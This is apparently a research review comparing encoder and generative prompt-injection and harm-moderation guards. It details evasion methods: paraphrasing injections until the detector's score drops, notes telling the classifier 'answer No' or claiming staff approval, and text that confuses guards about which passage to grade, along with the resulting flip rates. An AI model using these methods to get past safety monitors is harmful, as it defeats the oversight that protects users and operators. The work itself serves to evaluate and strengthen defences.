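The trigger-word row in Biswas's results has a likely cause in how encoders learn. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, argue that training examples of attacks resemble each other too much. If a word such as "override" appears mostly in attacks, a model can get most training examples right by flagging the word. They express the condition with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

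I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z)

Here x is a text, z is its label in the training data, and φ(x) is a surface feature, such as the presence of a certain word or the position of a sentence. When the surface feature predicts the label much better than the writer's intent does, training rewards the model for using the feature.

ProtectAI-v2 flagged 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of harmless prompts that contained three words common in attacks. The two groups also differed in other ways, so deleting the words from the second group and scoring it again was a better test. ProtectAI-v2's rate fell to 23.8%, and Prompt Guard 2's fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. The rate for a detector from the company deepset hardly changed (87.6% to 86.7%), because it flagged nearly everything.

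False alarms are a problem in themselves, and an attacker can also use them to learn what triggers a detector. If an encoder catches many attacks by their vocabulary, the attacker can avoid those words.

Generative models can learn shortcuts of the same kind. Li, Yu and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a chat model to resist injected instructions, by putting two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. The original Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. The StruQ version refused it 90% of the time but refused the first only 6% of the time, probably because planted instructions tend to come late in the prompt in the training data. Sensitivity to surface features therefore seems to come at least partly from training on a narrow set of attacks, and fine-tuning a generative guard on such a set may reproduce it.

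### Rewording an attack until it passes

Biswas exploited the encoders' content-keying to attack them. He took 91 injections, 13 from each of seven categories, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four paraphrases of each that kept the instruction but read like ordinary document text. For each detector, he then kept the lowest-scoring of the five versions, including the original. An attacker could do the same with access only to the detector's scores. Prompt Guard 2's false-negative rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, and ProtectAI-v2's from 64.8% to 86.8%. The paraphrases did not address the guard, so every change of verdict was evasion.

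Rewording an injection to look innocent to the detector also makes it less effective against the target model. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 38.5% of the original injections worked, compared with 15.4% of the rewordings chosen to evade Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% of those chosen to evade ProtectAI-v2. About one injection in six both passed the detector and still worked after rewording. The drop in effectiveness varied with the kind of attack. All 13 injections that told the model to write in emoji had worked originally, and after rewording nine passed ProtectAI-v2 and still worked. In three other categories no rewordings worked, but few of the originals had either.

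Biswas doesn't compare the one-in-six figure with the success rate of unaltered injections. In the larger set from which the 91 came, 23% of the unaltered injections passed the larger Prompt Guard 2 and took effect on the same target model, and 29% did so with ProtectAI-v2. An attacker who reworded every injection to get the lowest possible score would probably have ended up with fewer working attacks than one who changed nothing. Biswas didn't test a more careful attacker, who would reword only the injections that the guard catches and stop at the first version that passes. He considers his rate a lower bound, since a stronger rewriter with more attempts should do better.

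He also never ran the rewording test on the prompted judge. The judge separated hijack instructions from harmless documents much better than the encoders did, which is some reason to expect it to resist longer. But the same rewriter could search for versions that lower the judge's probability of "Yes", and the experiment doesn't show how far that probability would fall. We therefore know that the two encoders are easy to evade, but not whether they are easier to evade than a judge. Stronger attackers do better still against encoders. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that attacks adapted to the detector got past two of three fine-tuned BERT-type detectors more than 90% of the time.

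### An accuracy test that favors encoders

Jeon and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC defend encoders on accuracy as well as cost. They argue that judging whether a text is harmful requires understanding it but not writing anything, which suits a model that reads the whole text in both directions at once. Their guards judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, which is a different task from finding injections. They fine-tuned two encoders from the Ettin family, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, and compared them with prompted judges and fine-tuned generative guards on 42,899 examples. They produced the examples by putting 1,400 test prompts, which the encoders had not seen in training, to four chatbots using four attack techniques.

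The smaller encoder had an F1 of 0.547, lower than three prompted judges (0.767, 0.706 and 0.615) but higher than Llama Guard 4 (0.385), a judge built on Claude (0.319), Llama Guard 3 (0.309) and the StrongReject judge (0.289). The larger encoder had a lower F1, 0.449, because only 30% of its alarms were right. But it missed 14.6% of the harmful examples, compared with 42.2% for the smaller encoder and 65.8% for Llama Guard 4. On one machine, the smaller encoder processed up to 245 texts per second and Llama Guard 4 about 1.3. Jeon and colleagues conclude that encoders can serve as a first filter that passes harder cases to a larger model.

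These results are evidence against any general claim that encoders are inaccurate. Biswas tested detectors as released, and an encoder recently trained for its exact task can beat generative guards many times its size.

The labels make the ranking less reliable, however. Jeon and colleagues state that each example inherited its label from the test prompt, not from a reading of the chatbot's answer. A polite refusal of a harmful request would then count as harmful, and a judge that correctly passed it would be marked wrong. The published rates don't fit that description. Multiplying a guard's precision by the share of examples it flagged and dividing by its recall gives the share labeled harmful. For the larger encoder this is 0.304 × 13.4% / 0.854, or about 4.8%. Yet JailbreakBench, the smaller of the two benchmarks, alone supplies 100 harmful requests, about 7% of the 1,400 prompts. It is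 therefore unclear what the labels measure, which may partly explain the low F1 of judges that flagged many examples, such as the one built on Claude.

All four attack techniques aimed to get a harmful answer out of the chatbot, and none addressed the classifier. One sent the harmful request directly, another split it into harmless-looking questions and had the chatbot combine the answers, a third led up to it over several turns, and the fourth wrapped it in a fictional or professional setting. The guard saw only the final question and answer. Splitting the request was the hardest technique for the smaller encoder, which missed 50.6% of those cases, while the larger one missed 11.6%. Both figures come from attacks that made no attempt to fool the encoder, either by giving it instructions or by rewording the text until its score fell.

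## Two views of what written reasoning adds

An operator who chooses a generative guard must also decide whether it should write out its reasoning before giving a label. This written reasoning, called a trace, comes from the same model that might obey the card seller's line about staff approval. The scrutiny view holds that writing out the steps helps the guard notice such a line and discount it. The compliance view holds that each step gives the line another chance to influence the label. A third account holds that the label is determined before the model writes the first word, so the trace neither helps nor hurts much.

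### A trace that catches the note

Guard developers mostly argue that written reasoning improves accuracy. OpenAI's user guide tells developers, "When you require rationales, gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully," and its announcement of the model says that "reasoning helps the models generalize over newly written policies". In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards on 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps, and they credit this training with "better performance, explainability, and generalizability". *RSafe* (2025), a paper on another reasoning guard, comes closer to a claim about attackers in its subtitle, which presents proactive reasoning as a way to build robust and adaptive safeguards.

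The scrutiny view extends this case to text addressed to the guard. For example, the card seller's post ends with a line that claims staff approval and asks for the label "safe". In a trace that goes well, the guard first identifies the post as an offer of stolen card numbers and matches it to the rule on payment details. It then notes that the last line is addressed to the moderation system, not to buyers. It finds no exemption for approved posts in the policy, and infers that a real staff decision would come from the operator, not from inside the post. Finally, it finds no good reason for an honest seller to write such a line and outputs 1, the label for a violation.

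gpt-oss-safeguard's training should help with the step about where the line came from. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the model, OpenAI trained it to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. The seller's line arrives in the user message, so it has the lowest rank.

In the trace, the guard both discounts the line, by refusing to count it as a reason for "safe", and penalizes it, by treating it as a sign of bad faith. A guard that only discounts the line should have the same flip rate as with a neutral note, which was 10% in the earlier invented case. A guard that penalizes it could have a lower rate, because the line would make a borderline post look worse. It would also raise more false alarms on honest sellers who mention, say, that moderators restored their listing last week. The policy doesn't forbid such remarks, so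 flagging a harmless post because of one would misapply it. To find out whether a guard discounts or penalizes the line, experimenters need to add it to harmless posts as well.

Some evidence suggests that models infer bad faith, but it doesn't show that they need a trace to do so. Subramanian found that several generative judges became more accurate when he appended a note to the worse answer, and he suggests that they treated the note as evidence against that answer. One of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, had its thinking switched off and returned only a verdict and a probability. He had also told every judge to ignore instructions and claims about grading inside the answers. Evidence for the scrutiny view would therefore have to show that a trace adds something to the wariness that training and an explicit warning already produce.

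Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, argue that written reasoning improves a model's judgments. They ran the same small Qwen3 models as judges with thinking on and off, and found that the judgments were steadier with thinking on when they added irrelevant or misleading cues. They suggest that reasoning first helps a model ignore superficial features. But on safety questions, a detailed written rubric helped their two larger models more than thinking did. They attribute this to safety judgments depending on specific criteria that a checklist can spell out. A reasoning guard already has a policy in its prompt, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from having good criteria.

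### A trace that adopts the note

The same post can produce a different trace. The guard first describes the post as an offer of card numbers that may violate the rule on payment details. It then writes that, according to the post, staff have reviewed and approved it. Next, it writes that since staff have approved the post, the numbers probably belong to gift cards or some other authorized sale. The policy doesn't forbid selling gift cards, so the guard outputs 0.

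The error happens between the second and third steps, where the guard drops the words "according to the post" and starts using the seller's claim as a premise. The remaining steps follow sensibly from that premise. The claim could also mislead a guard that writes no reasoning, but that guard would have no intermediate text in which to restate it.

In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two answers after adding a short passage that endorsed the wrong one. They then read the traces of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models repeated planted phrases, such as a claim about what experts believe, and blended them into their analysis. In the examples, the traces shared seven or eight keywords with the planted text. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot tell outside text from their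 own reasoning, and call this a "more thinking, less robust" paradox. Shared keywords are weak support for this conclusion, because a trace that quotes a claim in order to reject it would share them too. The better evidence is that the models went on to reason from the claims, but it comes from a handful of case studies of models comparing answers, not of guards.

Another argument for the compliance view is how developers train these models. gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, a general reasoning model that follows its users' instructions. OpenAI's user guide describes the written policy as the guard's "governing logic", and OpenAI rewarded an internal predecessor for matching human experts' judgments when it applied a policy. This training makes a model attend closely to rules, definitions and exemptions, and an attacker can write a sentence that looks like any of them.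 The guide also recommends stating the required output format near the top of the policy and again near the bottom "to fortify compliance during reasoning". A seller who ends his post by requesting a certain label imitates that reminder, and his request comes after the operator's.

One result in OpenAI's technical report fits this worry. In one test, a system message forbade the model to output a phrase such as "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and a user message was written to elicit the phrase anyway. Higher scores mean better resistance. The larger guard scored 0.728, against 0.780 for the gpt-oss model it came from, and the smaller guard scored 0.512, against 0.639 for its parent. The guards did worse even though OpenAI had trained them to rank system messages above user messages. The larger guard did better than its parent on some related tests, such as keeping its system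 prompt secret, where it scored 0.993 against 0.832.

OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, where it doesn't recommend using the guards, and says it doesn't know why they tend to underperform. The parent and guard models both reason before answering, so the difference between them doesn't show what reasoning adds. At most, it suggests that training a model to apply policies doesn't automatically make it better at ignoring instructions from the wrong source.

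### A verdict that comes before its reasons

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and by then it may favor one label so strongly that no trace it is likely to write would change the outcome. The trace would then justify a verdict the model had already reached. If the seller's line worked on such a guard, it would have influenced the verdict while the guard was reading the post.

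OpenAI's user guide comes close to recommending this order for a label and its explanation. It advises developers to ask the model to "decide, then justify briefly", and its sample output puts the label before the rationale. A model writes its output in sequence, so a rationale that follows the label cannot affect it. However, the model still writes in its separate reasoning channel before producing either, and a request for a rationale might change what it writes there.

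The technical report warns that the guards' reasoning may also contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they are supposed to interpret. If a guard misstates the policy but still gives the label the real policy requires, the label probably didn't come from the stated reasoning. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens.

Some developers have built guards that reason without writing a trace. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes CoLaGuard, which learns from written rationales and then compresses them into internal steps. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a similar guard outscored its teacher, which does write a trace, in six of nine tests on prompts. These results suggest that a guard doesn't need to write out its reasoning.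 They don't suggest that it reaches its verdict before it reasons, because these models still compute intermediate steps. They also don't test whether the guards would resist a note addressed to them.

In its pure form, the no-effect account makes a claim about probabilities:

P(safe | x, T) = P(safe | x) for every trace T

where x is the prompt, including the post. An experimenter can test this by intervening on the trace. He takes the trace that the guard wrote for the seller's post without the approval line, inserts it after the post with the line, and lets the guard continue from there to a label. If the label changes with the trace, the account is wrong for that guard. A cheaper check compares the label the guard favors before reasoning with the one it gives afterwards. Agreement between them wouldn't prove the account, because useful reasoning often confirms a first impression.

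### What each account predicts

The predictions concern the flip rate on harmful posts.

| Account | Reasoning switched on | More reasoning effort | Note that commands | Note that asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | Flip rate falls | Falls further | Reasoning helps a lot | Reasoning helps less |
| Compliance | Flip rate rises | Rises further | Reasoning hurts if the note resembles a rule | Reasoning hurts as the claim becomes a premise |
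| No effect | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Switching reasoning on may also change how a guard reacts to irrelevant text, so the neutral note has to appear in both modes. The quantity to compare is

effect of reasoning = estimated obedience with reasoning − estimated obedience without reasoning

A negative value supports the scrutiny view, and a positive value supports the compliance view. The comparison should use only posts that both modes originally flagged. Otherwise, a mode that catches more of the difficult posts will seem easier to flip because it starts with more borderline flags. Subramanian compared judges this way, using only the items that both judges in a pair got right without the added text.

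Experiments should also compare the two modes within one model. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) includes guards trained to work with or without a reasoning trace. On custom policies, these guards did better with reasoning on, but even with it off they beat a guard that had never learned to reason. Part of the benefit therefore comes from training on rationales and remains when the model writes none. An experimenter who compares a reasoning guard with another vendor's non-reasoning guard would wrongly attribute that part to the trace.

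The effect of effort is harder to derive, because a longer trace gives the guard more chances to adopt the seller's claim and also more chances to catch it. OpenAI stresses the second possibility when it says that higher effort lets its guard consider more factors and trace through several sections of a policy. A simple model covers both. Suppose that at each step the guard has a probability r of restating the claim as fact and a probability c of recognizing it as planted, and that whichever happens first decides the label. Let f₀ be the flip rate without reasoning, which still applies to traces in which neither has happened. After k steps the flip rate is

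f(k) = f₀(1 − r − c)ᵏ + [r / (r + c)] × [1 − (1 − r − c)ᵏ]

As traces get longer, the flip rate moves from f₀ toward r / (r + c). Suppose f₀ is 25%, as in the earlier invented case. If c is 0.10 and r is 0.02, the flip rate falls to 19% after ten steps and approaches 17% in very long traces. If both are 0.06, it rises to 43% after ten steps and approaches 50%. Reasoning lowers the flip rate only when r / (r + c) is below f₀, so this guard would need to be more than three times as likely to catch the claim as to adopt it. A guard that flips on only 2% of posts without reasoning would need to be more than 49 times as likely. Traces of the same quality could therefore help a weak guard and harm a robust one.

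If c is exactly three times r, the flip rate stays at 25% for any amount of reasoning. An experimenter who varied only the effort setting might therefore accept the view that reasoning has no effect, even though the traces determined most of the labels. Only intervening on the trace would distinguish the two accounts.

The model's weakest assumption is that the first event decides the label. A guard might accept the claim early and reject it later, which would make long traces safer than the formula implies. It might also recognize the claim as planted and then reverse that judgment. Very long reasoning can also use up the available tokens before the guard reaches a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which studied how retrieved documents change guard verdicts, reports that high reasoning effort made one model somewhat steadier, while a smaller one ran out of tokens in about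 20% of cases. An experimenter has to decide in advance whether a missing verdict counts as a flip.

### Commands and assertions

The seller's line contains a command to label the post "safe" and a false claim that staff have approved it. An experimenter can test the two separately. The flip rate counts both guards that obey the command and guards that believe the claim, although believing the claim is less clearly obedience.

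A reasoning trace should catch a command more easily than an assertion. Buyers have no use for a moderation label, so a request for one in a sales post is out of place whether or not the offer is legal, and the guard can detect this without outside information. An assertion that staff approved the post resembles the facts a guard must weigh under its policy, and the guard can't check whether it is true. The guard has to take the less obvious step of recognizing that a post's own claim of approval isn't evidence of approval. If the scrutiny view is right, reasoning should therefore reduce flips from commands more than flips from assertions.

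On the compliance view, which injections benefit most from written reasoning depends on the mechanism. If planted claims work by becoming premises, assertions should benefit most, because a declarative sentence can enter the reasoning almost unchanged. If policy-trained guards defer to anything that resembles a rule, commands written like policy should benefit too. If reasoning protected the guard against commands but made it more vulnerable to assertions, that would partly support both views and give attackers a reason to switch from commands to false claims.

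A model that writes no reasoning can still react differently to commands and assertions. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested planted instructions on the decision model Jev in 510 cases where it had to choose an action. Markers telling the model to override its task reduced the influence of the planted text, while claims that the text was related to the task had small effects. Jev writes no reasoning trace, so a trace can't explain its lower susceptibility to commands. A comparison of commands and assertions in a reasoning guard therefore needs to include the same guard with reasoning off, to avoid attributing to the trace a difference that exists without it.

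The reasoning experiments mostly used planted assertions. Jayarao and colleagues told their judges that 90% of people preferred one answer, and Wang and colleagues found that a brief endorsement of the wrong answer did more damage than a longer argument for it. Neither team planted an order to return a certain verdict. The two teams disagree about whether reasoning helps. Jayarao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models, while Wang and colleagues mostly compared different models.

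Subramanian's notes come closer to separating claims from orders. One was a plain claim by the answer's writer to have checked every step, and another was an order formatted to look like a system message, so the two differed in apparent source as well as grammar. The third, addressed to the evaluator, combined a claim of verification with a request for a better rating. Biswas also used a mixed note, which told the guard that the content was verified safe and what answer to give. A flip in response to either mixed note could come from the claim, the request or both together.

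## Generative judge and encoders given the same note to the classifier

Biswas added one note to a set of attacks and scored them again with a generative judge and two encoders. The judge missed more attacks and the encoders missed far fewer, as one would expect if only the judge could obey the note. The effect on the judge was larger than the change in its miss rate suggests, but the experiment lacks the controls needed to show that obedience caused it. Tests on newer judges and on fine-tuned guards have mostly found much smaller effects.

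### One note, three detectors

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as in his main tests. Its score was calculated from its probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so it wrote no reasoning and its verdict involved no random sampling. The encoders were ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Each detector kept its threshold from the main tests.

He ended each of about 210 malicious inputs with a short note telling the classifier that the content was verified safe and that it should answer "No". These inputs were almost certainly his 60 harmful and 150 hijack instructions in documents combined, because the miss rates without the note match those of the two collections.

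| Detector | Attacks missed without note | Attacks missed with note | Catches lost | Catches gained | Average score without note | Average score with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 70.8% | 80.9% | 31 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 55.7% | 4.3% | 0 | 108 | 0.029 | 0.353 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 68.1% | 18.6% | 0 | 104 | 0.176 | 0.666 |

The judge's false-negative rate rose by ten points, which sounds modest. But its rates fit a set of 209 inputs, of which it missed 148 and caught 61 before Biswas added the note. It then lost 31 of those catches and gained 10 new ones:

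misses with the note = 148 + 31 − 10 = 169, and 169 / 209 = 0.809

flip rate = 31 / 61 = 0.51

The note therefore reversed half of the judge's correct flags. The ten-point rise understates this loss because new catches offset some of the lost ones, and because the judge misses 71% of attacks and so had few catches to lose. The flip rate is uncertain because it is based on only 61 catches, and its 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 63%.

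Without the note, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 93 of 210 attacks and ProtectAI-v2 caught 67. Both still caught all of these with the note added, though in samples of this size the true flip rates could be up to about 3% and 4%, respectively. With the note, Prompt Guard 2 also flagged 108 of the 117 attacks it had missed, and ProtectAI-v2 flagged 104 of the 143 it had missed.

Those new catches help an operator little, because an attacker who knows that the guard is an encoder can leave the note out and still get 56% of these attacks past Prompt Guard 2 and 68% past ProtectAI-v2. Against the judge, adding the note helps the attacker. If he can submit each attack both with and without it, 179 of the 209 attacks (86%) pass at least once.

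Even without the note, the judge missed 71% of the attacks in this set, while the encoders missed 56% and 68%. In Biswas's main results, the judge's threshold was too high for attacks in documents, while the encoders raised many more false alarms than the judge. He didn't test how the note would affect the judge at a lower threshold.

### Weak suspicions and firm verdicts

The judge gave most of the 61 attacks it caught a score below 0.5. Its average score over all 209 attacks was 0.049, so at most 20 could have scored 0.5 or more, since 21 such scores would by themselves push the average above 0.05. For at least 41 of the 61 catches, then, "No" was already the more likely answer, and the judge flagged the text only because its threshold was far below 0.5. The note lowered these small probabilities further and seldom, if ever, had to turn a confident "Yes" into a "No".

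Lukassen and colleagues found that most added cues mainly affect close calls, and an attack caught with a low score is nearly a close call. The 51% may therefore overstate the same note's effect on attacks that the judge recognizes clearly, such as direct injections. Biswas's calibration figures imply that the judge gave direct injections an average score of about 0.38, and the ones it caught an average of about 0.56, compared with about 0.17 for the attacks it caught in the note test.

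The difference matters because the judge's clearest lead over the encoders was on direct injections, where it missed 31% and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 53%. Biswas didn't test the note on direct injections. If it changed the judge's verdicts there at the rates seen in documents, the judge would miss about 64% and lose its lead. If it changed only a tenth of the firmer catches, the judge would still be well ahead.

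The encoder result also depends on a very low threshold. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the 210 original attacks an average score of 0.029, so at most 12 of them could have scored 0.5 or more. At that ordinary threshold, it would have caught almost nothing even without the note, so the note could have caused few additional misses. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of thresholds for prompt-injection detectors, also found that both sizes of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds, on a mixture that came mostly from the collection Biswas used.

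### Why the encoders' scores went up

Biswas describes the opposite movements as a double dissociation. He thinks the judge partly follows the note, while the encoders react to its vocabulary. The encoders' scores go up because the note is full of commands and resembles the injections in their training data. He attributes the increase to content-keying rather than robustness to the instruction, and says the same tendency makes the encoders miss hijack instructions with harmless wording.

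The first half of this reading, that the note pushed the judge toward "No", has some statistical support. If the note had been equally likely to move a verdict in either direction, a split as uneven as 31 to 10 would occur in fewer than two of 1,000 such experiments. These statistics can't show whether the request or some other property of the added words caused the shift.

The second half needs refining for Prompt Guard 2. In Biswas's other experiments, its larger version scored benignly worded commands, such as one to reply in another language, close to zero, both alone and inside documents. Commanding phrasing alone evidently doesn't trigger it, and a note that calls its content safe isn't harmful either. The trigger is probably narrower. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to find explicit jailbreaking techniques, and a sentence that dictates a verdict to a checker looks much like one.

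Li and colleagues, who compared judges with purpose-built guards, found a similar reaction in the same model to a sentence that contained no command. They took texts with planted instructions and added a statement that the input was a training example and not a real attack. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 66% of the texts without the statement and all of them with it. They suggest that a model trained on injections takes a sentence about the input as a sign of an attack. The word "attack" may also have contributed, but they didn't test versions of the sentence without it.

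The rise in encoder scores has appeared with two different notes and two collections of injections, so it is not specific to one note or to Biswas's documents. For Prompt Guard 2, however, only a single model family is involved. The result is partly defensible because the encoders did what their makers trained them to do. A note that tells a guard what to answer is itself an injection, so an injection detector that flags it is correct.

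This also makes the judge's failure more striking, because Biswas had asked it whether the input contained a prompt injection, and the note was a second, more obvious one. With the note added, the judge passed 31 attacks it had previously flagged.

### An encoder trained on something else

Encoders for other tasks have no such training. The online marketplace needs a fraud guard, and a fraud or toxicity encoder learns from posts with those labels. Few of its training examples would contain a message to the moderation system, so there is no particular reason for its score to rise when a post includes one. The score could stay the same, or fall as ProtectAI-v2's did inside innocent documents in the filler experiment.

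An injection detector can't do the marketplace's job either. On a public set of harmful requests, Li and colleagues found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 16% and the smaller one 8%. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that, on a larger collection, Prompt Guard 2 detected 37% of harmful texts and Llama Guard detected 97%.

Harm moderation would be a cleaner test of whether a model obeys the note than injection detection, because the note doesn't change the correct label. An offer of stolen cards is a violation even if the seller claims that staff approved it. In injection detection, the note can change the label. A harmless newsletter that ends with an order to the classifier arguably contains an injection, so an encoder that flags it isn't clearly wrong.

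Neither Biswas nor Li and colleagues gave a note to an encoder trained on harmful content. Their encoder results cover only injection detectors from two makers, so they don't show that, in general, a note will leave an encoder's verdict unchanged or make the encoder more likely to flag the input.

Biswas also tailored the note to the judge. "Answer No" fits the question in the judge's prompt, but it refers to nothing in an encoder, which has labels such as "benign" and "malicious" and no question to answer. The comparison therefore tests the encoders with an attack made for a different kind of model. The equivalent attack on an encoder is a rewording that lowers the encoder's score, and Biswas's rewordings got nearly every attack past the larger Prompt Guard 2. The two experiments used different sets of attacks, but they suggest that each design is weak against the attack made for it.

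### The notes and inputs that are missing

Biswas calls the judge comparison exploratory because he didn't plan it before seeing his main results, and he recommends repeating it on other detectors and data. The paper and its appendices report no test with a neutral note, so the 51% is a raw flip rate that may include flips any added text would have caused. Obedience would account for only 18 of the 51 percentage points if an irrelevant sentence of the same length had flipped 20 of the judge's 61 catches, and for 46 points if it had flipped 3.

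The neutral note matters more than usual because the inputs were short. Half of the 250 sampled document inputs that Biswas measured had 19 tokens or fewer. A one-sentence note could double the length of such a text and move the planted instruction from the end to the middle. Either change might lower the judge's probability of "Yes" even if the judge followed no instruction.

Two studies of decision models show how comparison with a neutral note can change the interpretation of results. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) compared an instruction to prefer one of two texts with an inert note of about the same length in the same position. On two of its datasets, the instruction's net effect on three models' choices ranged from 0.6 points away from the requested text to 8.4 points toward it. Jev's verdict still flipped on 3.5% of the items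 in the case with the 0.6-point shift, so counting flips alone would have suggested an influence that the net choices don't show. Lukassen and colleagues used a neutral note as the reference in a statistical model of flips. Three of their cues, including distracting content and extra length, flipped verdicts no more often than the note did.

Biswas also added the note only to malicious inputs, so an encoder that flagged every text containing the note would look almost perfect. Testing harmless texts as well would show whether the encoders still told attacks from ordinary documents. Some of these texts should have wording close to the note's, such as an inspection report that declares a product verified and safe, because flagging them would clearly be wrong. Both encoders had already raised many false alarms on harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks.

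Adding the note to harmless inputs would show whether the judge can still separate them from attacks. If the note lowered scores on harmless documents as much as on attacks, attacks might still score higher, and the operator could catch some of the missed ones by lowering the threshold. If it lowered mainly the scores of attacks, the judge would have lost the ability to separate the two. AUROC measures this separation, but Biswas reports it only for inputs without the note.

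He also didn't check whether the attacks still worked with the note attached. The planted instruction was meant for the language model that reads the document after the guard. That model would also read the final request to answer "No", and might follow it instead of the attacker's original instruction. His rewording experiment had shown that changes which help an attack get past a detector can weaken its effect on the target, so some of the 31 newly missed attacks may have stopped working.

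Finally, Biswas tested only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model with no training as a guard, and gave it only one task description. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the wording of the description made a large difference to another small judge, so an explicit warning about messages to the classifier could plausibly have changed the outcome. It could also have caused more false alarms.

### Notes to newer judges and fine-tuned guards

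Li and colleagues came closest to a replication by sending the same added text to several kinds of guard. For input moderation, they tested five prompted judges from the GPT and GLM families and the decision model Jev on 100 harmful requests. Some additions addressed the judge directly, claiming approval or ordering it to give a certain answer, and others offered an excuse, such as academic research. None got more than 6% of a system's correctly flagged requests through, and an order to ignore the question got none through.

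Even the 6% may be mostly noise. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two judges with the largest effect, changed its decision on 7.5% of inputs when Li and colleagues sent them again unchanged. That figure counts changes in both directions and includes harmless requests, so we can't just subtract it from the 6%. Long passages of harmless padding with no instructions got 0% to 5% of the requests through. If a judge followed the notes to any great extent, they should have got clearly more requests through than the padding did.

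These results differ sharply from Biswas's 51%, and any of several changes could explain part of the difference. The newer judges are far more capable, the task was to detect harm rather than injection, and each judge received the content inside marked boundaries after a system message with detailed questions. Li and colleagues also used thresholds of 0.35 and 0.70 for most decisions, so a judge had to express real suspicion before a request counted as flagged. The effect isn't always small with strong judges, since forged records of earlier safety checks got GPT-6 Astra to pass 33% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged.

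Li and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned generative guard, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, on phishing. It flagged 52 of 100 phishing emails. When they added a statement that the email was a training example, it let through 62% of those 52, or about 32 emails. The five prompted judges let through between 0% and 28% of the emails they had flagged before, and Jev let through none. Llama Guard 3 gave the same answer every time they repeated an email, so chance can't explain the change.

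This is the largest effect in their study and the nearest parallel to Biswas's judge, but it is weak evidence that the guard was following instructions, because the added sentence contained a false claim and no instruction. The guard may have taken the claim as a fact about the email, or the extra sentence may have shifted its verdict toward "safe" without the guard interpreting it as a claim. The study also didn't compare the guard with an encoder on this task, because Prompt Guard 2 doesn't detect phishing. The same statement raised one purpose-built guard's detections on one task and lowered another's on a different task.

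Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested notes on five generative guards that their makers had trained for safety. The notes contained only instructions, such as to disregard the preceding text. The flip rates are for the most successful instruction against each guard, at a threshold of 0.5 for the four that return a score.

| Guard | Harmful items flagged without a note | Flip rate with the strongest instruction |
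|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 | 6.2% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 | 7.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 | 20.2% |

Four of the five guards lost far fewer flags than Biswas's judge, although three of those four are less than half its size. ShieldGemma lost 20.2% of its flags, more than the 10% maximum that Kanwat had predicted for every guard before running the tests.

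Kanwat also added ordinary harmless text, the control that Biswas left out. It flipped 4.3% of Shieldstral's flags, so the best instruction gained only about 3 points over it. On Llama Guard 3 it flipped 41.2%, many times more than any instruction did. Subtracting the harmless text's flip rate from an instruction's would put the estimate of obedience for this guard far below zero, though the estimate is rough because the harmless text may have been longer than the notes. The guard's verdict is sensitive to almost anything that follows the harmful request. This makes it unclear how much of the 62% loss on phishing came from the sentence's content, although Li and colleagues tested a larger version of the model.

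A smaller test on gpt-oss-safeguard used wording closer to Biswas's. The test used 30 harmful requests that the guard had flagged. An order to answer with the label for "safe" got 20% of them through, while an assertion that the content was safe got none through. The confidence interval for the order is 10% to 37%, so the size of the effect is uncertain but unlikely to be zero.

These guards can be vulnerable even when instructions rarely flip their verdicts. Kanwat's main finding is that text which confuses a guard about which passage to grade can clear at least 93% of flagged items on each of the five, when the attacker picks the best variant for that guard. The attack works without the guard following an instruction, and on some of the five a plain order to ignore the harmful text has no effect. An attacker can therefore exploit the shared prompt even when a generative guard doesn't follow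 his instructions, and a test that measures only whether it follows them would rate that guard as safe.

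## Whether the weakness comes from generating text or from training

All five guards in Kanwat's test are generative, yet the most successful instruction against each reversed from 0.7% to 20.2% of its flags, depending on the guard. This wide range suggests that something other than the generative design matters more. "Encoder" and "generative" each cover three properties that a developer can choose separately: the direction in which the network reads (its backbone), the form of its output, and whether its input describes the task. If obedience to injected instructions depends on only one of these, comparing an encoder with a generative guard won't show which.

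### Three properties behind two names

In an encoder, every token takes in information from every other token. In a decoder, the type of network behind chat models, each token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens, which lets the model generate text one token at a time. A developer can also turn a decoder into a classifier by attaching an output layer that returns a score for each label.

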